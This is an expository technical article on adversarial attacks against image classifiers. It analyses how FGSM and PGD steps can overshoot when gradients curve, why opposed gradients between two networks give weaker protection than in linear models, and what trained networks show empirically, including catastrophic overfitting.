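# Opposed gradients, overshooting adversarial steps and decision boundaries in neural networks

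## Gradients, adversarial steps and decision boundaries

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still recognize it. The standard way to make one for a neural network is to compute the gradient of the model's error, which shows how the error changes with each pixel, and then change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. Two separately trained networks often misclassify the same altered image, so some researchers have looked for models whose gradients point in opposite directions, hoping that a change that harms one will help the other. This reasoning is sound for linear models, but it may not hold for neural networks because their gradients can change over the length of an adversarial step.

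In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies adversarial examples under evasion attacks, which alter the input of a model already in use. It reports adversarial examples for linear spam filters as early as 2004 and for deep image classifiers from 2013. It also says mitigation needs more research, after stronger attacks broke a long series of published defences.

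### Scores, loss and margin

A classifier takes an input x, for instance the pixel values of an image written out as a list of numbers, and computes one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Write z_k for the score of class k and y for the correct class. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

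The number p_k is the model's confidence in class k. Classifiers are normally trained with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, which measures how bad a prediction is when the correct class is y. The loss is close to zero when p_y is close to one, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

The margin m is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, and the inputs at which it equals zero form the decision boundary. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, call this difference the "logit margin" and use "margin" for the distance from the input to the nearest point of the boundary. They warn that a larger logit margin does not always mean a larger distance. An input with a large logit margin can still be close to the boundary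 if the logit margin falls steeply between them.

With two classes there is only one wrong class, and the loss depends on the margin alone. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_y) gives p_y = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and therefore

L = log(1 + exp(−m))

*Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (2023) makes the same rewriting for classes labelled +1 and −1. On the boundary the margin is zero, the confidence is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, so a two-class model is wrong wherever its loss is above that value. Differentiating with respect to the input gives

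∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇m

Here ∇L is the input gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each input number, with the model's weights held fixed. The factor 1 − p_y is always positive, so the loss gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to the margin gradient.

Cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, is the usual measure of how well two gradients agree. It is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal gradients and −1 for opposite ones. Gradients are opposed when their cosine similarity is at or near −1. With two classes, switching from loss to margin reverses the direction of both models' gradients, which leaves the cosine unchanged, so the loss gradients are opposed exactly when the margin gradients are. With more classes the match is only approximate, because the loss gradient combines contributions from all the wrong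 classes, weighted by their probabilities, while the margin gradient includes only the highest-scoring wrong class.

### Two landscapes with one name

The loss depends on both the weights θ and the input, and researchers use "loss landscape" to describe how it varies with either. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) plots the loss as the weights move along a random direction. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) plots it over altered copies of one image, with one axis along the sign of the input gradient. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack changes the input to raise it.

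Both appear in a single formula from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data (E denotes the average). The loss over inputs and the loss over weights are different landscapes, so a fact about one does not necessarily hold for the other. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compared plots of the two and found that a network's robustness correlated with the shape of the loss over inputs, but not with its shape over weights.

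In either landscape, a critical point is a point where the whole gradient is zero. Its type depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning*, the point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, a local maximum if all are negative, and a saddle if some are positive and some are negative. For example, the function f(a, b) = a² − b² has a saddle at the origin, where it curves upward along a and downward along b.

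A turning point is a much weaker condition than a critical point. Along a straight line in direction v, the slope of the loss at any point is the dot product ∇L · v, which is zero wherever the gradient is perpendicular to the line, however large the gradient is. On the line b = 1, the function above becomes a² − 1 and turns at a = 0, yet the full gradient there is (0, −2). The difference matters for images because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. A critical point requires all 3,072 slopes to be zero at once, while a turning point requires only the slope along the line to be zero.

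### One step and many steps

An attack works within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change it may make to the input. The most common measure of this change is the max norm, the size of the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) uses the customary budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

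The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It replaces the loss by its straight-line approximation at x, so that a perturbation δ changes the loss by ∇L · δ. Under the max norm each pixel has its own allowance of ε, and the best use of it is to move every pixel by the full amount in the direction of its slope:

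x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum has one term per pixel, so thousands of tiny increases can add up to a large effect even when the change to the image is too small to see. In 2014 experiments on the MNIST handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, FGSM gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

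FGSM reads the gradient once and then makes the whole move. Projected gradient descent, PGD, moves in smaller steps and reads the gradient afresh at each new point:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is usually a fraction of ε. The projection Π brings the point back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For the max norm, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Attackers often run PGD several times from random starting points and keep the result with the highest loss. PGD can follow a curved loss because it recomputes the gradient at each step, though each step still has a finite length. A failed run does not prove that a model is safe. Boytsov and colleagues trained image classifiers that showed gradient masking: PGD mostly failed on them, although another attack found adversarial examples within the same budget for nearly every image.

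These attacks assume that the attacker can compute the target model's gradient. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model, make adversarial examples against it and submit them to the target. A perturbation transfers if it is made against one model and also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between an ordinary maxout network and one trained partly on adversarial examples. FGSM examples made on the ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, while examples made on the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one. This asymmetry shows that transfer depends on which model the attacker starts from, as well as on how alike the two models are.

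### Two linear models at one input

Suppose two linear models, A and B, both classify an input x correctly. The margin of a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the straight-line approximation is exact at any distance:

m_A(x + δ) = m_A(x) + g_A · δ

m_B(x + δ) = m_B(x) + g_B · δ

Suppose A and B both classify x correctly, so both margins are positive, and their gradients are exactly opposed, so that g_B = −c·g_A for some positive number c. To fool A, a perturbation δ must reduce A's margin to zero or below, so g_A · δ must be at most −m_A(x). The same perturbation changes B's margin by −c·g_A · δ, which is at least c·m_A(x), so B still classifies the perturbed input correctly and its margin is larger than before.

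The two boundaries are parallel and x lies between them. Moving x toward one boundary moves it away from the other, so no perturbation of any size crosses both. Two models have opposed boundaries when no perturbation within the budget fools both, so in this case opposed gradients guarantee opposed boundaries for every budget. The guarantee applies only to this input. At another input, the same two models need not be opposed, or even both be correct.

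Gradients that are only nearly opposed give a weaker result. The two boundaries are then no longer parallel, so they meet somewhere, and a large enough perturbation gets past both. Let each boundary lie at straight-line distance r from x, and let the cosine similarity of the gradients be s. The shortest perturbation that reaches both boundaries has length

r · √(2 / (1 + s))

For orthogonal gradients, fooling both models takes a step of about 1.4r, only 41% larger than the step needed to fool either one. At s = −0.5 it takes 2r, and at s = −0.98 it takes 10r. For linear models, the cosine is therefore a useful measure of joint protection even when it is above −1, as long as the attacker's budget is known.

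Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, the standard linear two-class model, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation that the max norm allows. Their model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. The step cannot overshoot, because a linear model's margin always rises, always falls or stays level along a straight line.

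### When the models are not linear

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, applied the linear picture to neural networks. They trained groups of networks to have misaligned gradients and gave a cosine similarity of −1 as the ideal for two models, reasoning that no perturbation would then fool both. They describe the gradient as the direction of steepest increase "locally around x", but their conclusion covers every perturbation within the budget, and the gradient at x does not determine the loss at the far end of a step. It is therefore unclear how much of the guarantee holds when the margins can be nonlinear.

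The gradient at x would stay accurate over a whole adversarial step if networks were nearly linear over that distance. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they were, and took the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the scores are exactly linear. If the claim were right, an image and its FGSM copy would lie in the same region. They did not, and the line between them crossed significantly more regions than a line in a random direction did. The gradient at x therefore changes before the step ends, but the loss does not necessarily reverse, since the slope may change only a little at each border.

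Mądry and colleagues had already found that some adversarial perturbations have a negative dot product with the input gradient. To first order, such a perturbation lowers the loss, and it could never make a linear model misclassify an input that the model had classified correctly. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that these perturbations caused errors in the networks they tested, within the perturbation budget. The perturbations came from PGD runs with random starts rather than from the gradient of a second model, so the finding does not show how often an attack on one network would harm another in this way.

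A step overshoots when it passes a turning point, so that the effect the gradient predicted weakens or reverses. Overshoot has opposite consequences depending on which model it occurs in. In the attacked model, it favours the defender. An FGSM step against model A raises A's loss at first, but the loss may peak partway along the step and then fall. If it falls far enough before the step ends, A classifies the altered image correctly and the attack fails, although a shorter step in the same direction might have worked.

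Now suppose a second model, B, has the opposite gradient at x. The same step at first lowers B's loss and widens its margin, as in the linear case. Partway along, B's loss may reach a minimum and start to rise. If the step continues far enough, B's confidence in the correct class falls below its starting value, and the input may then cross B's decision boundary. If A also misclassifies the input at that point, the same perturbation fools both models, even though their gradients at x were exactly opposed. Whether the input can cross B's boundary within the perturbation budget depends on how sharply B's margin curves along the step and how large that margin was at x.

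## How a step of finite length overshoots

A second-order expansion of the loss along the step shows where model B's loss turns. Let v be the direction of the step, with length one, and let t be the Euclidean distance travelled, so that the step passes through the points x + tv. The expansion is

L(x + tv) ≈ L(x) + t (∇L · v) + (t²/2) (vᵀHv)

where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, use this expansion to relate robustness to curvature. The term in t is the straight-line prediction on which FGSM relies. The term in t² contains vᵀHv, the curvature of the loss in the direction of the step. Write κ for this curvature.

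### The turning point and the safe distance

Suppose the step follows model A's gradient and model B's gradient is exactly opposed. B's slope along the step is then −g, where g is the length of B's gradient, and B's loss is

L_B(t) = L0 − g·t + κ·t²/2

The slope of the quadratic approximation at distance t is −g + κt, so the loss falls to a minimum of L0 − g²/(2κ) at t = g/κ. It then rises, returning to L0 at t = 2g/κ. A longer step raises the loss above L0, making B worse. If κ is zero or negative, the approximate loss keeps falling as t increases.

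The value of κ at x describes only the start of the step, so a guarantee needs a bound that holds all the way along. *TRS* (2021), a paper on ensembles with low transfer, defines a model as β-smooth if its input gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. B's slope at distance s is then at most −g + βs. Integrating from 0 to t gives

L_B(t) ≤ L0 − g·t + β·t²/2

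The right-hand side is below L0 for every t between 0 and 2g/β, so a step directly against B's gradient cannot raise B's loss above its starting value unless the step is longer than 2g/β. This is a worst-case bound, and the loss may stay below L0 for much longer steps.

The two-class loss depends only on the margin and turns exactly where the margin turns, so B can overshoot only if its margin bends. Positive curvature in the loss is not enough, because cross-entropy curves upward even when the margin is a straight line. For a linear model with confidence p, the curvature along the gradient is p·g²/(1 − p). With a loss of 0.1 and a slope of −0.2, this is about 0.38, and g/κ predicts a turn at t ≈ 0.53. The linear model's loss actually keeps falling, because the higher-order terms missing from the second-order expansion cancel the predicted rise.

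ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so networks built from them are piecewise linear. Their gradient jumps at the borders between linear regions, so no finite β bounds how fast it changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues get round this by measuring how much the gradient changes between points a finite distance apart. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) instead allows the gradient to change by a fixed amount e plus an amount that grows with distance. If the growing part is at most β times the distance, the same integration gives a safe distance of 2(g − e)/β. There is no guarantee if e is as large as the gradient itself.

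### One step that fools two opposed models

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two-class models A and B both start with a loss of 0.1, which is a confidence of about 90% in the correct class. Their gradients have length 0.2 and a cosine similarity of −1. Both losses have curvature 4 along the step, and the quadratic formula holds exactly over the distances considered:

L_A(t) = 0.1 + 0.2t + 2t²

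L_B(t) = 0.1 − 0.2t + 2t²

| Distance t | Loss of A | Confidence of A | Loss of B | Confidence of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 90.5% | 0.100 | 90.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.115 | 89.1% | 0.095 | 90.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 86.9% | 0.100 | 90.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.700 | 49.7% | 0.500 | 60.7% |
| 0.55 | 0.815 | 44.3% | 0.595 | 55.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.940 | 39.1% | 0.700 | 49.7% |

A's loss reaches the boundary value of log 2, about 0.693, at t ≈ 0.50 and B's at t ≈ 0.60, so a step of length 0.6 makes both models misclassify the input. Because the gradients are opposed, B's confidence in the correct class rises at first, but only until t = 0.05 and by less than half a percentage point.

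The extra distance to B's boundary has a simple form. Let c be the rise in loss needed to reach the boundary, here 0.593. Solving the two quadratic equations gives

t_A = (√(g² + 2κc) − g)/κ

t_B = (√(g² + 2κc) + g)/κ

and the difference is 2g/κ, or 0.1 in the example. When two models share the same starting loss and curvature, this is all the protection that opposed gradients provide along the line. With no curvature, A would reach a loss of 0.693 only at t ≈ 2.97, and B would never reach it. The curvature brings A's boundary about six times closer and puts a boundary for B in the path of the same step.

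A theorem by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also leads to 0.50 for A. It gives lower and upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that raises a quadratic loss to a threshold, and the bounds are equal when the gradient lies along the direction of greatest curvature. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average alignment between these two directions was 0.43, compared with roughly 0.02 for random directions. Because opposed gradients lie on the same line, a step along A's gradient may also follow a direction in which B's loss curves strongly.

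### Small gradients at well-fitted inputs

For a given curvature, the turning point g/κ is closer to x when the gradient is smaller. Gradients tend to be smallest at the inputs a model fits best. With two classes, the loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y, so it vanishes as the confidence p_y approaches one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that the same happens with any number of classes.

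The smoothness inequality also limits how large the gradient can be when the loss is small. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the bound on L_B has to be at least zero at t = g/β. This requires g ≤ √(2βL0), and therefore

2g/β ≤ √(8·L0/β)

With β = 4, the safe distance is at most about 0.45 at an input with a loss of 0.1 and about 0.045 at one with a loss of 0.001. The distance over which opposed gradients are guaranteed to help therefore shrinks as the fit improves.

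High confidence does not necessarily mean that the margin turns nearby. Multiplying a two-class model's scores by ten leaves its predictions and the places where its margin turns unchanged, but makes the loss gradient at a confidently classified input far smaller. The factor 1 − p_y also reduces the curvature of the loss there. A small loss gradient indicates a nearby turn only if the margin is also nearly flat at x, or bends sharply.

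*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) avoids much of this ambiguity by measuring curvature relative to the gradient. It estimates the effect of a perturbation of length t as t‖∇f‖(1 + tC), where C is this relative curvature. A small gradient at x makes a model robust to very small noise. But if the curvature is large, the gradient grows quickly nearby, and slightly more noise can cause a misclassification. If two models have equally small gradients, the one with lower curvature is more robust.

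### A full step that misses its own target

A second invented example shows how overshoot can save the attacked model. Let t now be the fraction of a full step, and suppose that A's margin along the step is

m_A(t) = 0.5 − 3t + 3t²

The margin's starting slope is −3, so the straight-line approximation predicts a margin of −2.5 at the end of the step, which in a two-class model would mean about 8% confidence in the correct class. The actual margin reaches zero at t ≈ 0.21, falls to −0.25 at t = 0.5, returns to zero at t ≈ 0.79 and is back at its starting value of 0.5 at t = 1. The full step therefore ends in the correct region, even though A misclassifies more than half of the points along the way.

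An attacker could find these errors by trying several step lengths in the same direction. PGD with the usual settings would find one at its first step. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a step size of a quarter of the budget and describes this as consistent with common evaluation protocols. Such a step moves A to t = 0.25, where the margin is about −0.06. Resistance to FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially because *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found sharp curvature of this kind near the data in networks trained against single-step attacks.

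Overshoot in A can also prevent any single step from fooling both models. If A had the margin above, it would be correct again by t = 0.85. If B became wrong only after that point, no step along this line would fool both, although each model is wrong somewhere on it.

### Why sign steps are long

The safe distance is a Euclidean length, whereas attack budgets usually limit the change to each pixel value. A full sign step changes every one of the d pixel values by ε, so its Euclidean length is

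√(d·ε²) = ε√d

For a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072, a step with ε = 8/255 has a length of about 1.74. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph with ε = 4/255, the length is about 6.1. Clipping the altered image to the valid pixel range makes some steps slightly shorter. Each pixel barely changes, but the image moves a considerable distance in input space. Doubling the length of a step doubles the straight-line term of the expansion and quadruples the curvature term.

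A sign step also differs slightly in direction from the gradient. If A's and B's gradients are exactly opposed, B's slope along A's sign step is minus the sum of B's absolute pixel slopes, divided by √d. This slope is never steeper than g, so the safe distance is usually somewhat shorter. It covers the whole CIFAR-10 step of 1.74 only if β is at most about 1.15 times the size of B's slope along that step. With a larger β, the step might still be safe, but the inequality would not guarantee it.

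### Oscillation in iterated attacks

Individual PGD steps can overshoot too. For example, the loss might peak when one pixel's value is 0.3α higher than it is now, where α is the step size. A sign step moves the pixel by the full α however small the gradient is, which takes it 0.7α past the peak. The gradient there has the opposite sign, so the next step returns the pixel to its starting value, and the attack can alternate between these two values indefinitely.

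Steps proportional to the gradient can converge on a peak of the loss because they shrink as the slope does. Suppose the loss curves downward at a rate κ near its peak, and each step is η times the slope. Each step then multiplies the signed distance to the peak by 1 − ηκ. The attack converges if ηκ is below 2, but it crosses the peak at every step when ηκ is between 1 and 2. Above 2, each step leaves it farther from the peak. Sign steps don't shrink this way, so an attack that uses them has to reduce α to converge.

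*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that cycles are common on images that withstand PGD. Most of the cycles it describes have a different cause from the single-pixel example. The attack appears to be heading for a peak outside the budget. Each sign step pushes the image past the limit, the projection brings it back, and the image ends up alternating between two points on the edge. In one CIFAR-10 cycle, the cosine similarity between successive sign patterns settled near 0.7, which means that each step reversed direction on about 15% of the pixel values and kept pushing the rest the same way.

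Doldo and colleagues observed no cycles in the interior of the budget. They suspect this is because most of the budget's volume lies near its edge in high dimensions. An attack could in principle oscillate around an interior peak, and a smaller step would then let it converge, but the peak might lower the model's confidence without changing its prediction.

Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD from Croce and Hein, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point it has found. Across 43 defended models attacked using the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD, which used momentum and steps of ε/4. With steps this short, better control of their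 size makes little difference on average, although it can matter for individual models.

### Confidence near a boundary and beyond it

A low-confidence region is a set of inputs at which the model's highest class probability is below some chosen level, such as 90%. Every decision boundary has one around it, because the two highest scores are equal on the boundary, so neither class can have a probability above one half. The scores change continuously, so confidence stays low nearby. With two classes, confidence is below 90% wherever the margin is between −2.2 and 2.2. If the margin changes at a steady rate s per unit of distance along a step, the region is about 4.4/s wide in that direction, so models with steeper margins have narrower low-confidence regions.

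B's low confidence can make an ensemble wrong even when B is still right. Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities from A and B. After a step of 0.55 in the first worked example, A gives the correct class a probability of 44.3% and B gives it 55.2%. The average is just under 50%, so the ensemble misclassifies the input.

A step that crosses a boundary passes through the low-confidence region but can end well beyond that region. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input x, a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100% as x is multiplied by ever larger numbers. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so a point moving outward in a straight line eventually stays in one of them. The scores there are linear, so the gap between the highest score and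 the others grows in proportion to the distance, and the softmax turns that gap into near certainty. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical score gradients within a region, a very mild condition for a normally trained network.

The theorem concerns unlimited distances, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. To measure the effect in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for an MNIST network. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the valid range. After the researchers forced these values back into the range, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 99.9% of the images with more than 95% confidence.

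Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on adversarial images much closer to the data. They ran 80 PGD steps against a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual size. The network's average highest confidence was 1.000 on these images and 0.949 on ordinary test images. PGD searches for inputs with a high loss, so this does not show how confident a second model would be after a step made against the first. Training a network to be uncertain around noise images reduced the figure to 0.633, so high confidence is not inevitable at this range either.

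### Random networks that barely curve

In some networks the loss is nearly linear over the length of an adversarial step. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer, random weights and a single output whose sign gives the class. With inputs scaled to Euclidean length √d, where d is the input dimension, the size of the output and the length of its gradient both stay roughly constant as d grows. For smooth activation functions, the output's curvature is at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

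At these magnitudes, the step does not overshoot, because the gradient has hardly changed by the time the output crosses zero. On the straight-line approximation, the output reaches zero at a distance of |f|/‖∇f‖, which is of order one. By the turning-point formula, any turn is at a distance of order √d or more, again apart from logarithmic factors. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a single gradient step changes the sign of the output and is only about 1/√d times as long as the input.

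The proof for smooth activations requires the hidden layer to be smaller than exponential in d. The proof for ReLU networks also requires at least about d·log²(d) hidden units. A ReLU network's gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, but few units switch over a short step. For d = 3,072 and a step of length one, the proof bounds the chance that a given unit switches at about 7%. A step can therefore cross many linear regions while the gradient stays almost the same. In experiments with one hidden layer, a gradient step changed the sign of the output for every tested input once d and the width were both above 50.

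Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to random ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. They also showed that the result fails if the number of layers grows as a sufficiently large power of d, because the network then computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a wider range of activation functions.

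Opposed gradients protect as they do for linear models over distances at which two networks are this close to linear. Bubeck and colleagues show near-linearity only for steps whose length becomes a vanishing fraction of √d as d grows, while a full sign step with a fixed ε has length ε√d, a constant fraction of √d. The short step that is enough to fool A falls within the proven range, but a step that uses the whole budget may not.

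The theorems also apply only to networks with random weights, and training changes those weights. Bubeck and colleagues point out that some adversarially trained networks resist one-step attacks but fail against many-step attacks, which would be hard to explain if every network were nearly linear over the whole perturbation budget. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks initialized with random weights stay nearly linear after training.

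## Overshooting measured in trained networks

Researchers look for overshoot in a trained network by moving an image along a line and recording the network's scores, loss or prediction at each distance. Most of the experiments below measure the attacked model as the image moves in a direction that should raise its loss. The experiment closest to the case of opposed gradients moves the image in the direction that should lower the loss.

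### Walking backward along the gradient

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues plotted the predictions of five ImageNet classifiers over a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was the gradient direction of VGG-16, one of the five networks, and the other was a random perpendicular direction. They used the loss log(1 − p_y) instead of cross-entropy, but the two gradients point the same way because both losses depend only on p_y and rise as it falls.

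Moving forward along the gradient lowered VGG-16's confidence in the true class and soon led to a wrong label, as expected. Moving backward, which should raise that confidence, also reached the decision boundary, and much sooner than moving in the random direction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinearity of the loss. At larger distances the gradient points in a very different direction, so continuing along the original line no longer raises the probability of the true class.

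The finding concerns a single network, but it also describes what happens to the second model in an attack on an opposed pair. If some model A, whatever its architecture or training, had a gradient exactly opposed to VGG-16's at this photograph, a step up A's gradient would move the image along the backward line, and a long enough step would make VGG-16 misclassify it.

The result comes from one photograph, and Liu and colleagues do not report the length of the backward walk. A random direction is also a weak comparison, because the five networks still classified between 67% and 86% of the test images correctly after the addition of random noise with a root-mean-square change of about 24 pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255. A boundary could therefore be much closer than the one in a random direction and still lie outside the usual budgets. A full sign step with ε = 4/255 has a root-mean-square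 change of 4, while most of Liu and colleagues' attacks had one of 17 or more. The backward walk shows that a second model can overshoot across its boundary, but not that it does so within the usual budgets.

Liu and colleagues also moved a photograph forward along VGG-16's gradient and recorded the predictions of a different network, ResNet-152. ResNet-152 soon misclassified the image, then alternated between correct and wrong labels before settling on wrong ones. They counted four separate intervals of misclassification. The average cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients was 0.02, so a linear approximation of ResNet-152 would typically have predicted little change in either direction. With such alternation, a short step can transfer, a longer one can fail and a still longer one can transfer again. Liu and colleagues therefore tested closely spaced distances to find the shortest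 step that fooled both networks, because a search that repeatedly halved the range would have assumed a single crossing.

Their accuracy figures also suggest that long steps sometimes fail to fool the attacked model. ResNet-101 still classified 13% of the images correctly after a single sign step with a root-mean-square change of about 23, but none after an iterative attack of similar size. The single step may have overshot, or it may have gone in a poor direction from the start. Accuracy measured at one distance cannot distinguish between these explanations.

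### Curvature learned from one-step attacks

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples alongside or instead of ordinary ones, can make the loss more curved. Tramèr and colleagues studied versions of two ImageNet networks, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2, trained partly on examples from a one-step attack called Step-LL. This variant of FGSM takes a sign step toward the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Training used a budget of at most 16/256.

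Over 1,000 test images, a single Step-LL step on an ordinary Inception v3 reached an average of 19% of the highest loss that an iterative attack found. On the adversarially trained version, it reached only 7%. For Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%. The iterative attack may have missed the maximum loss, in which case the true shares are even lower.

The loss near the image was steeper in the adversarially trained Inception v3 than in the ordinary one, with an average gradient length of 0.17 compared with 0.10, so a flat loss does not explain why a single step did little. The step did little because the gradient pointed the wrong way. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations was 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the ordinary network. The similarity was low even without adversarial training, so at this budget the gradient at the image was a rough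 guide in ordinary networks too.

Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of the trained Inception v3 at the points

x + ε₁·g + ε₂·g⊥

where g is the sign of the model's own gradient and g⊥ is a sign vector orthogonal to it. They took g⊥ from the gradient of another Inception network whose adversarial examples transferred to the trained one. The plots show sharp curvature close to the image, and the gradient there poorly reflects the shape of the loss farther out.

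If the misleading curvature is confined to a small area around the image, an attacker can avoid it by moving the image at random before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget for a random sign step and the other half for a Step-LL step. The table gives the resulting error rates on 10,000 test images with a budget of 16/256. The last column shows an attack with two gradient steps.

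| Network | Share of best loss found by Step-LL | Error, Step-LL | Error, random step then Step-LL | Error, two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 19% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | 7% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 17% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL | 8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

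Against the adversarially trained Inception v3, an attack worked better when its first step was random than when it followed the gradient. The reverse was true for the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. The random step helped against the ordinary networks too, which suggests that their loss is also less smooth near the data.

This happens because the training loss includes only the point that the one-step attack finds. A network can lower that loss by becoming robust throughout the budget, or by changing the shape of its loss so that the attack finds a harmless point. Inception v4, which was undefended, misclassified 31.1% of the images perturbed using the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 39.2% of those perturbed using the ordinary Inception v3. The training had therefore weakened the attack itself. The adversarially trained network was also more vulnerable to perturbations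 from other networks, with error rates of 35% to 36%, than to those from its own gradient, with an error rate of 26.6%.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds perturbations made on other networks to the training data. Those networks' weights stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken the perturbations. In two versions of Inception v3, this brought the share of the best loss back up to 13% and 18%. The highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. Attackers with access to the networks' own gradients still succeeded by iterating their attacks or starting with a random step.

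### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained on FGSM examples can gain robustness for many epochs, or passes through the training data, and then lose it within a single epoch, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a case in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. These accuracies are for test images, so the network had overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images.

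Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found images that the network classified correctly before the FGSM step and at its end, but misclassified somewhere in between. They call this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they tested 100 distances along each step and calculated the share of images misclassified at some point in between, among those classified correctly at both ends. The margin along these steps behaves as in the invented example of a full step that misses its own target, which is direct evidence of overshoot in the attacked model.

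In one run of "fast" adversarial training, which uses FGSM from a random starting point, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. The distortion disappeared at about epoch 45 and the network became robust again, but both problems returned at about epoch 72 and lasted for the rest of training. Networks that Kim and colleagues trained against multi-step attacks never showed distortion.

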